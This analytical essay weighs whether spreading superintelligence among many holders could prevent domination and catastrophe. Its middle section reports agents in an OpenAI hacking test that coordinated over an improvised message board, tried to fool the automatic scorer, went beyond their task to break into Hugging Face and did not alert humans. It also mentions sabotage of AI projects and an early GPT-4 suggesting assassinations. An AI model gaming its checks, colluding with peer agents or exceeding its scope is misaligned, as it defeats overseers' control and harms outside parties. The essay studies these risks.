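North Korea illustrates a risk of spreading superintelligence only among governments. Its nuclear weapons protect the regime from foreigners, but its citizens have no comparable threat to hold against the regime. The commenter argued from this example that a world in which only large actors held such threats would be a world of North Koreas. Felix drew the opposite lesson, that the world would have been better off if North Korea had never obtained the bomb. He compared giving everyone unrestricted superintelligence to giving each North Korean citizen a nuclear weapon.

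### Copying the strongest

Holders may not need alliances or threats to keep one another in check if they can keep up with one another. The strategy-stealing argument for this is named after a proof about games such as Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and the first to connect two opposite sides wins. Around 1949 the mathematician John Nash showed that the player who moves second in Hex cannot have a guaranteed way of winning. If such a method existed, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow the method too, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

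Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied the idea more loosely to AI. Suppose unaligned systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, divided equally among 99 groups. If each group can gather influence as effectively as the unaligned AI, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI does, so people keep 99%.

Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use, a group of people with similar resources has a corresponding one that would gain them as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can later use however they choose. This is plausible because, for example, if an unaligned AI can grow rich by investing cleverly, an aligned one can make the same investments and give its owner the profits. Christiano considered the assumption a reasonable starting point and did not claim to have proved it.

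The same argument would apply to holders with aligned systems. A leader with 40 units could use its system to invent, invest and build, but the nine others have systems about as good, and together they could do one and a half times as much. Shares would therefore stay roughly the same. That would protect the holders from one another, but it would do nothing for anyone who starts without a share.

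The assumption compares groups of similar size, so it doesn't imply that a holder with 6.7 units can copy a strategy that takes 40. If the next generation of systems took 30 units to build, none of the nine could build it alone, though any five of them could do it together. Majorities also have an advantage. Christiano noted that a majority can copy a minority's strategy, but a minority can't copy a strategy that depends on having most people on its side. With ten holders and none above half, each holder's share is safe only while no majority forms against it. So the small holders need to coordinate here too, although this may mean no more than sharing the cost of a data centre.

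Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and he thought the difficulty of alignment was the most important. If developers can build very capable systems but can't make them serve anyone in particular, then building the most capable system advances only whatever goals that system happens to have. Successful alignment would remove this problem but not several of the others, which concern differences between the competing people or goals.

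Because humans are fragile, a holder trying to keep a population alive has to spend resources protecting it, while a rival that doesn't care who survives can threaten to release a plague. Holders may also have to shield themselves from information they need if a rival's system can manipulate them, and some causes may be easier to argue for than others. Bargaining can favour particular values too, since a party that cares less about a disaster has less to lose if talks fail.

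Recklessness is perhaps the strategy that matters most among holders in a race. A holder that skips safety tests will move faster than one that runs them, and the careful holder can copy it only by accepting the same risk of catastrophe. If many holders copy it, their shares may stay equal while everyone becomes less safe.

Value alignment adds a similar problem. A holder whose system refuses to blackmail or help with a coup cannot copy the strategy of a rival whose system will do both. The refusals could still be worth having, especially if most holders accept the same limits and punish those who don't. But Christiano's argument works best between holders who are equally willing to do anything, and a world of such holders would be frightening for other reasons.

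An obedient AI can fall behind rivals because of its owner's mistakes. A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that an AI that respects a user's poor short-term choices will do much worse than a rival that plans without deferring to a user. Christiano replied that he meant something broader, an assistant that a user could tell to acquire influence and keep it under the user's control. He conceded that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and said this probably belonged on his list.

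### Would good systems police bad ones?

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, told Time in 2024 that if someone made a badly behaved AI system, smarter and better ones would take it down, and he compared them to the police and the army. He had argued publicly on Facebook in 2019 that a system built only to destroy a dangerous one would win if both had the same computing power, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human.

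The virus is a poor example for his purpose because if a narrow attacker can destroy a more intelligent target, a malicious person could build one to destroy the good systems. Defenders also will not always have equal computing power, particularly if the dangerous system belongs to the leader.

The comparison with the police leaves out most of what makes the police effective. Officers have a duty to intervene, powers that others lack, and courts and governments above them. Among many equal holders, nobody has that position. A system that merely follows its holder's intentions will act against somebody else's dangerous system only if its holder tells it to, and the holder may prefer to leave the job to others. For aligned systems, LeCun's claim therefore reduces to whether the holders will form a coalition. It is a separate claim only if the systems act on good values of their own, notice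 wrongdoing unprompted, and do something about it.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is relevant to that last possibility. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of the targets could not be broken into this way. Many agents therefore faced an impossible task, and some looked for ways to cheat.

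OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another. But they all installed software from the same internal store, where some noticed traces of the others and began leaving messages. Within days about 1,200 agents were using this improvised message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

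The agents organised themselves well. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed the work on. They developed rules for vetoing one another's plans and, after a case of mistaken identity, began signing messages cryptographically. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own test results, because the information would help the others. Wijk and colleagues saw hardly any agents free-riding on the others' work, a problem that would weaken a coalition of states.

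The agents did little to police one another. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but more than 90% of those already active on the message board when the attack began soon joined in. One noted that the attack went beyond the intended scope but continued anyway, citing "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, which it considered social engineering, and the agent that proposed the plan obeyed. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead.

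These systems knowingly did what their developer did not want, so they were not aligned in the sense used here, and their behavior can't show that aligned systems would cooperate against their holders. An aligned agent would have stopped when its instructions told it to. OpenAI also didn't assign any of them to watch the others. A system trained to do that, and able to contact a human directly, might have raised the alarm on the first evening.

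The attack does undermine the hope that AI systems will police one another simply because most are decent and clever enough to recognise wrongdoing. The agents often did recognise it. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could have led them to treat requests on the board as instructions. If so, a trait useful in ordinary work was enough to turn potential witnesses into participants.

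Some caution about the attack's significance is reasonable. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune in July, before METR published its findings, that the agents were ultimately trying to complete a task humans had given them, had not set their own goals, and could not keep themselves running. OpenAI could still shut them down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). METR's evidence complicates Jackson's first point, since agents spent much of their effort on one another's problems, sometimes to the detriment of their own. His last point still matters, because outside control worked after restraint within the group had failed.

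The attack also depended on how similar the agents were. About 95% ran on a single research model and almost all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Different companies' systems might not treat one another as peers so readily. But bad behavior isn't limited to OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents running on models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

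Diffusion to individuals could mean a billion personal agents running on five companies' models, with only five kinds of judgement among them. A flaw in one model, or a tendency in its copies to side with one another, could affect hundreds of millions of agents, which would probably fail in the same way on the same day. Those agents would be poor guards against one another, however loyal each one seemed to its owner in normal use. But if their alignment held, organising as quickly as the OpenAI agents did would be an advantage, because a threatened holder's allies could coordinate in hours.

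People did eventually investigate the attack, and they had to use AI to do it. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack and the only one of them publicly available. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was examining. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage their work, but expects this will probably change with future models.

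Several developers could help here, because an investigator could choose a model that had no part in the offence. OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's system read its agents' private reasoning, though it had limited how much of that reasoning METR's investigators could quote, to protect its trade secrets.

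## Can diffusion keep pace with the leader?

Coalitions, threats of retaliation and copying can restrain a leader only if the other holders have systems nearly as capable as the leader's. Premise 2 of the diffusion answer is that they will. Whether it holds depends on how quickly the leader advances and how quickly everyone else learns to do what the leader can already do.

Buterin compares these two speeds in *Balance of power*. Where there are economies of scale, an organisation with twice its rival's resources makes more than twice the progress, so a year later it has more than twice the resources. If nothing slowed this down, one organisation would end up far ahead of everyone. In the past, Buterin argues, large organisations were held back because they wasted a lot of effort on internal conflict and coordination, and because their knowledge leaked to others. Automation reduces the wasted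 effort, because an organisation that employs fewer people has less to coordinate. Less knowledge leaks because, as he argued in his case for compulsory diffusion, modern products let people use a technology without controlling it. A factory owner who bought a loom could take it apart and build another, but someone who sends questions to an AI model only gets answers.

### A small model of catching up

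A small model can show how fast diffusion would have to be to keep pace with the leader. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its quantities for AI. Let *L* be the leader's capability and *F* a follower's.

Yearly increase in *L* = *aL*ᵏ

Yearly increase in *F* = *aF*ᵏ + *d*(*L* − *F*)

The constant *a* sets the general pace of research. The exponent *k* measures economies of scale. When *k* is above 1, doubling an organisation's capability more than doubles its progress. The last term is diffusion, which is larger when the follower is further behind because there is more to learn. The speed of that learning is *d*.

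The leader grows at the proportional rate *g* = *aL*ᵏ⁻¹. Suppose the follower is behind by a small fraction *x*, so that *F* = (1 − *x*)*L*. Its own research makes it grow at about *g*(1 − (*k* − 1)*x*), which is slower than the leader by (*k* − 1)*gx* because it has less to work with. Diffusion adds about *dx* to its growth. The follower therefore gains on the leader only if *dx* is larger than (*k* − 1)*gx*. Since *x* appears on both sides, it cancels out:

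*d* > (*k* − 1)*g*

If *k* is 1, any amount of diffusion will eventually close the gap. If *k* is above 1, the follower needs faster diffusion whenever the leader speeds up.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's growth rate *g* | 1 a year | 10 a year |
| Doubling time at that rate | About 8 months | About 25 days |
| Economies of scale *k* | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Diffusion speed *d* must exceed | 0.1 a year | 5 a year |
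| Catch-up time must be shorter than | 10 years | About 10 weeks |

The catch-up time, 1/*d*, is how long a follower would need to close the gap if the leader stood still and the follower kept learning at its initial pace. A catch-up time of ten years is easy to achieve, but ten weeks is hard, since many organisations take longer than that to hire someone.

The fast case is roughly what some writers expect from recursive self-improvement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI doing world-class research around the clock at 100 times human speed. They point out that even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Sceptics reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change anything, which would keep both *g* and *k* lower.

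In the model, *g* also rises over time whenever *k* is above 1, so diffusion that is fast enough today may be too slow later. In the slow case with *d* at 0.15, comfortably above the threshold, the follower gains on the leader for about three years and four months but closes only 9% of the relative gap before the leader pulls away again. Within six years, the gap is as wide as it was at the start. In the fast case without diffusion, the leader's capability in the model becomes infinite after ten weeks. No real process does that, because chips, electricity and time for experiments run short. Premise 2 could still hold in a world of rapid self-improvement if these shortages slowed the leader before its lead became decisive.

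### How far behind are the followers?

People usually measure the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models in months. Even if that lag stays constant, the gap in capability can grow. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as a follower four months behind. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot on 20 April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 158.2. These scores have margins of error of several points in each direction.

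In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, so the general gap may have widened slightly since then. The gap in hacking skills seemed to be narrowing. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that two recent Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models that were 4 to 7 months older. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

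The newest figures are less favourable to the followers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on hacking in October 2026. It reports a lag of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. These tests differ from the earlier ones, so they don't prove that the gap is growing, but none of the measurements shows open models about to catch up.

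Some of these estimates of the lag are probably too short. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But according to the post, the gap may also look larger than it is, because the outside companies that run open models for testers may run them badly.

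An open model can also match an older closed model while remaining well behind the frontier. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after its release. Both scored 51 on an index where the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The British institute and its American counterpart later found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 was the best open model at attacking software but still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Companies also finish their models some time before releasing them, and none of these figures include that head start.

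These lags give a rough idea of *d*. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every four months, and a follower stays four months behind, at half the leader's level. If all the follower's progress comes from diffusion, *d* must be about 2.1 a year. This overestimates *d*, since the makers of open models also make progress through their own research. Even so, the estimate is less than half of the 5 that the fast case requires, though far above the 0.1 that the slow case requires.

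Even if diffusion is too slow to close the gap, it can stop the gap from widening. In the fast case, with *d* at 2.1 and the leader's growth rate held at 10 a year, the follower would settle at about a third of the leader's capability. Several followers at that level might restrain the leader if they acted together. Their own AI systems might also help them learn faster when they needed to, which would raise *d*.

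The large American companies are much closer to one another. Between February and April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch's index. So far, a few companies under one government are nearly equal, while everyone who depends on published weights is several months behind. Individuals who want to run a model at home may wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

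A lag is useful because it gives developers time to let defenders try a dangerous model first. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

### Would governments allow it?

Some of this diffusion happens only because leaders permit it. For instance, a follower can train its model on a leading model's answers only if it can get them. Governments can interfere too, as they did in 2026 with the suspension of Claude Fable 5. In a footnote to *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, takes "the government shutdown of Fable" as a sign that governments will not allow wide distribution of systems that do superhuman work on AI and weapons.

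One suspension is weak evidence for such a broad prediction. It shows that a government will act against a commercial model that ordinary customers are already using. But this case was easy because Anthropic runs Fable on servers it controls, so the authorities had only one company to deal with, which would not be true of published weights.

The leading open models also come mainly from Chinese companies. If the United States suspended every powerful American model, people elsewhere could still download Chinese ones, which, judging by the measured lags, would match the suspended models some months later. Both governments would have to want to stop diffusion at the frontier for it to stop. Restrictions by only one of them could even widen the gap between officials and the public in its own country, if officials kept using models that the public had lost.

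### The first mover

Herd's main argument against diffusion, made in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), is that whoever attacks first will probably win. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, because the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values. If the leading group doesn't use its system to stop others from building one, AGIs capable of recursive self-improvement will spread to more and more holders. Eventually somebody will tell such a system to hide, build robot factories out of sight, make itself more intelligent and attack once it has a weapon that works.

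Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. In such a game, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, and nobody can punish a traitor later. He expects the worst people to move first, since better ones would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

In his 2026 post, Herd argued that older balances of power are a poor guide. States could get used to muskets or nuclear missiles because the weapons changed slowly enough for each side to work out what the others could do. Superintelligence would keep producing new weapons and better AI, so the players' abilities would change before they could settle into a balance. Herd thinks mutual destruction might deter attacks for a transitional period, but not for long afterward. He concludes that a single holder or small group would be less dangerous than widespread possession, although he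 would prefer a slowdown to either. He thinks spreading today's open models, however, probably makes the world safer.

A commenter on the earlier post saw a tension between two of Herd's claims, that a leading group would find it hard to stop everyone else from building AGI and that the first attacker would probably win. If a first attack can defeat everybody, the commenter argued, the leading group could use the same means to stop its rivals. Herd answered that a successful attack can still be difficult and bloody. He expected decent people to put it off and leave the opportunity to someone worse.

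Economies of scale also weaken the part of the argument in which Herd's attacker hides and then outgrows everybody, because a secret project has to start small. In the model with *k* at 1.5, a project with 1% of the leader's capability grows at only a tenth of the leader's rate, so it would fall further behind while it hid unless the leader had stopped improving. The conditions that make a first move decisive therefore favour someone already near the front. A small holder could still cause a catastrophe, but would be unlikely to end up ruling the world.

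The prisoner's dilemma also fits only some holders. A holder who would rather rule alone than share power gains by attacking even when everyone else is peaceful. One who is content with a share has no reason to attack unless he expects to be attacked, and others may be able to reassure him. Herd himself thinks that a few governments, each with its own system, could survive for a while, as the nine nuclear states have so far.

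### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a way to stop the first mover before it gets that far. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it loses control of the system, which threatens everyone, or keeps control and can dominate them. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project, and a state that knows this has little reason to begin. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

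The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival would begin by spying on the developers' messages and phones. It could then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed poorly and its developers didn't know why. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would follow, then missile attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think protecting data centres is impractical. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long and would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

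This plan is attractive for diffusion because it doesn't require followers to learn faster. In the model, sabotage lowers the leader's growth instead of raising *d*, so it could preserve a balance even when catching up is impossible. But in the fast case, rivals would have about ten weeks to notice the project, agree on what it was, decide to attack and succeed. They might notice too late if the acceleration came from better software running on machines that looked the same as before.

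Deterrence also needs a clear line that everyone understands. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to publish their escalation steps, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services, which a state might otherwise bomb by mistake. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules.

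Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the threat is dependable. They think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project. Missile strikes would risk war between China and the United States, which both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over something that looks harmless. But a state might accept that risk, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it saw clearly that its rival's AI was improving itself explosively. If they are right, the threat becomes credible only very late, when the leader may already have much of what it wanted.

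The plan also abandons most of what supporters of diffusion want. It works only if the holders are few, rational and easy to find, so Hendrycks and colleagues would keep AI that can produce weapons of mass destruction among responsible states, and they oppose publishing its weights. They reject a single national project because they expect rivals to sabotage it. They don't want the standoff to last for decades, and hope states will use it to negotiate and then slowly develop superintelligence under joint supervision, with an agreement on sharing the benefits.

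### Access for allied states

Most countries have neither a leading AI company nor the means to sabotage one. A newsletter post from Forethought assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and proposes a plan for countries like Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It advises them to make the United States want to share, and not to try to develop leading models themselves, because catching up would be very hard.

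The main bargaining advantage of America's allies is that America needs them to compete with China. They make chips and chipmaking equipment, which they could trade for guaranteed access to the best models. Data centres on their soil would give American companies a reason to support the arrangement. The post argues that the allies also need a credible alternative, and the only one is to supply China instead.

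Even a good agreement would be vulnerable once the United States had superintelligence and no longer needed other countries. One proposed solution is to give allies a way to disable American data centres if America broke its promise, a form of mutual sabotage agreed in advance. Another is to build the superintelligence so that it refuses to help crush other countries. This would bind the United States only if no American could retrain, replace or switch off the system, so it would mean permanently handing some military and political power to an AI. Forethought calls that degree of surrender "insane" from one point of view, and says it would be hard to verify. An inspector would have to predict who would win a struggle between the system and its owners.

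The plan lets allies use a system that somebody else controls, which is the situation Buterin warns about. Access could still make them rich. If most of the value from AI comes from combining it with factories, experts and customer relationships, and many of these are outside the United States, AI companies may capture only a small part of the gain. But the allies' bargaining power would shrink as the United States pulled ahead, so Forethought wants them to press for guarantees now.

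### Catching up can be dangerous too

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 against an American race for superintelligence. The three risks in their title are losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the technology. Their discussion of war suggests that rapid diffusion could tempt a leader to use its advantage before it disappears. Scholars since Thucydides have thought that wars become more likely when one power grows faster than another, and states that feared a rival's rise have sometimes attacked before it was too late. A leader that sees its advantage shrinking may feel this fear as strongly as a follower that sees the gap widening.

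AI also makes it harder to know who is ahead. Governments can count aircraft and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. The months of disagreement over how far open models lag are a mild example. Two states might each believe they would win a war and be ready to fight it. One might not know that its rival had already broken into its systems.

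The worst fear is that superintelligence could leave a rival unable to retaliate, by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by shooting down every missile it fires. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such efforts, even by a superintelligence. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived, and so expect *d* to stay high. Rendall and colleagues reply that this fear, even if unjustified, could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

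They also see reasons why nobody may attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them slow to start a preventive war, though also slow to take safety seriously. China doesn't obviously behave, at least in public, as if it were racing. If it isn't, American talk of a race could lead it to start.

Their advice includes sharing alignment research, a kind of diffusion that would not shift the balance of power much. No state gains when a rival loses control of its superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But unlike these devices, which don't improve the warhead, a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably would also make it more useful in war.

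## How likely is a catastrophe when many people could cause one?

Even if the others keep up with the leader and nobody dominates, the holders still pose a danger to one another. The strongest objection to spreading superintelligence widely is that, among enough holders, somebody will want to use it for mass killing, and no defense will stop everyone who tries.

### If nuclear bombs were easy to make

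In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb. It turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. A government that learned of this could close its physics departments, but people would try to guess why, and scientists in other countries would make the same discovery.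 It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. In Bostrom's optimistic version of the story, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities, and the survivors live under strict surveillance without electricity or glass. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. At present no state can reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely.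 Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. He finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or at least 8,000 people today.

Whether 8,000 such people could devastate the world depends on how easy the weapon is to make and how much damage it does. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism would then become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably escape. If the same five people could make a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

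A government could try to reduce the number of people whom the threat of punishment would not stop, but this would help less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving this residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next weapon will be. If one attacker can kill 15% of humanity, which is over a billion people, it makes no difference whether there are 8,000 attackers or 4,000. If each can kill a million, it takes about 1,200 of them to kill that many. There are about ten doublings between 1 and 1,200. If the number of attackers needed is equally likely to fall in any of them, halving the residual changes the outcome in at most about one case in ten.

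Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned of the dangers of relying too heavily on governance.

### Obedient systems and malicious holders

Bostrom's argument is about technology in general. Superintelligence is relevant because a system better than any human at inventing could find black balls much sooner and explain them to anyone who asked.

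Michael Nielsen argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that alignment does not remove the danger of catastrophe, because an entirely obedient system could do enormous damage on the orders of Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo. He thinks it matters little whether a machine or a person is in charge, since the danger comes from how much power the system confers. He also thinks that people who find a machine rebellion implausible wrongly conclude that superintelligence would be safe.

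In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out that making a system follow its principal (the party whose intentions it follows) more reliably makes it more dangerous if the principal is malicious. They call a version of this the "bad principal problem". They also cite an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. A tester who posed as someone trying to slow down AI progress reported that it suggested assassinating leading AI researchers, and named them. OpenAI never intended to release that version, but it was doing what its user seemed to want.

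Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) extends the argument to alignment research, much of which he thinks brings catastrophic capabilities closer. Companies have commercial reasons to do this research, since controllable products are easier to sell, and their progress lets them build and deploy stronger systems sooner. Guest and colleagues are more optimistic, and are confident that alignment research can be very beneficial overall if governments deal with the side effects. But to reduce the risk from people who would direct AI to harmful ends, they recommend keeping malicious people away from large computing clusters and limiting the release of weights for the most powerful models. Buterin's proposal to tax companies that keep their weights secret would instead encourage companies to release them.

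If "aligned" means obedient, premise 1, that systems stay aligned as they pass to many holders, does not support premise 4, because an obedient system would be unsafe in a murderer's hands. A misaligned system would be unsafe there too.

### One weapon without a defense

Felix, who argued for a joint American and Chinese monopoly in *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, thinks a single counterexample is enough to defeat the diffusion plan. Some technologies clearly favour the defender, such as cryptography, where encrypting a message takes little computation and breaking the code is extremely hard. But supporters of diffusion need defenders to have the advantage, or the threat to be at least manageable, for every weapon that superintelligence could invent. If just one weapon is cheap, catastrophic and impossible to defend against, giving everyone superintelligence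 for their own protection helps the worst people most.

Defenses would have to work against every kind of catastrophic weapon, because an attacker can pick whichever one the defenders have handled worst. If there were 20 kinds, and defenders had an independent 95% chance of having a working defense against each, they would have only a 36% chance of having one against all 20. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since better sensors, factories and scientific advice would help against many weapons at once.

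Felix also claims that spending on defense has to grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while spending on attack grows only linearly. He gives no model for this, and his examples support a weaker claim. Launching two pandemics at once costs an attacker about twice as much as launching one, and the defenders need the capacity to handle both. Someone who can't get a nuclear missile past an interceptor can leave the bomb in a shipping container near Washington. In examples like these, defenders have to pay to cover every route, while an attacker pays for only one. With 50 routes, that might cost the defenders 50 times as much, without any exponential growth.

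Nielsen calls the worst kind of discovery a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that an ordinary small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. Some recipes might be extremely hard to defend against, no matter what other technology existed. His examples are an easy way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he considers implausible, and self-replicating destructive machines, which he takes more seriously. He expects that people will eventually discover such recipes under present institutions, and that superintelligence will speed this up.

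He admits that this is an intuition and offers no detailed argument for it. He suspects that physicists and chemists share it more often than economists do, because they have a better sense of what undiscovered possibilities matter may hold. The intuition is also hard to support with examples, since any recipe that a person can already describe did not take superhuman intelligence to find, and describing one in detail might help someone follow it. So neither side can settle the argument by listing weapons, and supporters of diffusion have to make a bet about technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

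Seth Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that AI differs from firearms because a gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, whereas AI that can improve itself and invent weapons is "like a gun that can turn into a nuke". He thinks preventing destruction would require surveilling everyone, which would create the concentrated power that diffusion was supposed to avoid.

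Bostrom describes a version of such surveillance in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would scan the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers would intervene before an attack. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He says he has left out most of the arguments against it, which he assumes his readers know.

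The objection that wide access makes catastrophe likely is strongest against giving everyone full capabilities. A dozen governments could hold systems able to invent a weapon that can't be defended against and never use it, just as nuclear states have not used their weapons in war since 1945. But they would have to keep both the systems and the instructions for making the weapon from everyone else.

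### The yearly hazard

A simple formula shows how the danger depends on the number of holders. Let *N* be the number of holders, *p* the chance that any one of them attempts a catastrophe in a given year, and *q* the chance that defenses stop an attempt. A particular holder then causes a catastrophe with probability *p*(1 − *q*), since the attempt has to happen and also succeed. The year passes safely only if this is true of none of the *N* holders, so

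Yearly hazard = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *q*))ᴺ

When the result is small, it is close to *N* × *p* × (1 − *q*), the average number of successful attacks a year. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Holders | Chance that each attempts it in a year | Attempts that defenses stop | Average attempts a year | Yearly hazard | Time until a catastrophe is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | None | 0.01 | 1% | 69 years |
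| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 90% | 1 | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 8 billion | 1 in 100 million | 90% | 80 | 99.97% | 1 month |
| 8 billion | 1 in 100 million | All but 1 in 80,000 | 80 | 0.1% | 690 years |

Suppose a million actors hold superintelligence instead of ten, each is a thousand times less likely to attempt a catastrophe, and defenses stop nine out of ten of their attempts. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is still almost ten times as high as with ten holders. If eight billion people held it, and each had a one in 100 million chance of attempting a catastrophe in a given year, there would be about 80 attempts a year. To keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, defenses could fail only about once in 80,000 attempts, and the chance of a catastrophe within a century would still be almost 10%.

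One in 100 million is also an optimistic figure if Bostrom is right about the residual of people who would try to cause a catastrophe. If there are 8,000 of them, and each tries about once in ten years, there would be 800 attempts a year. To keep catastrophes to an average of one per thousand years, the defenses could fail only once in 800,000 attempts.

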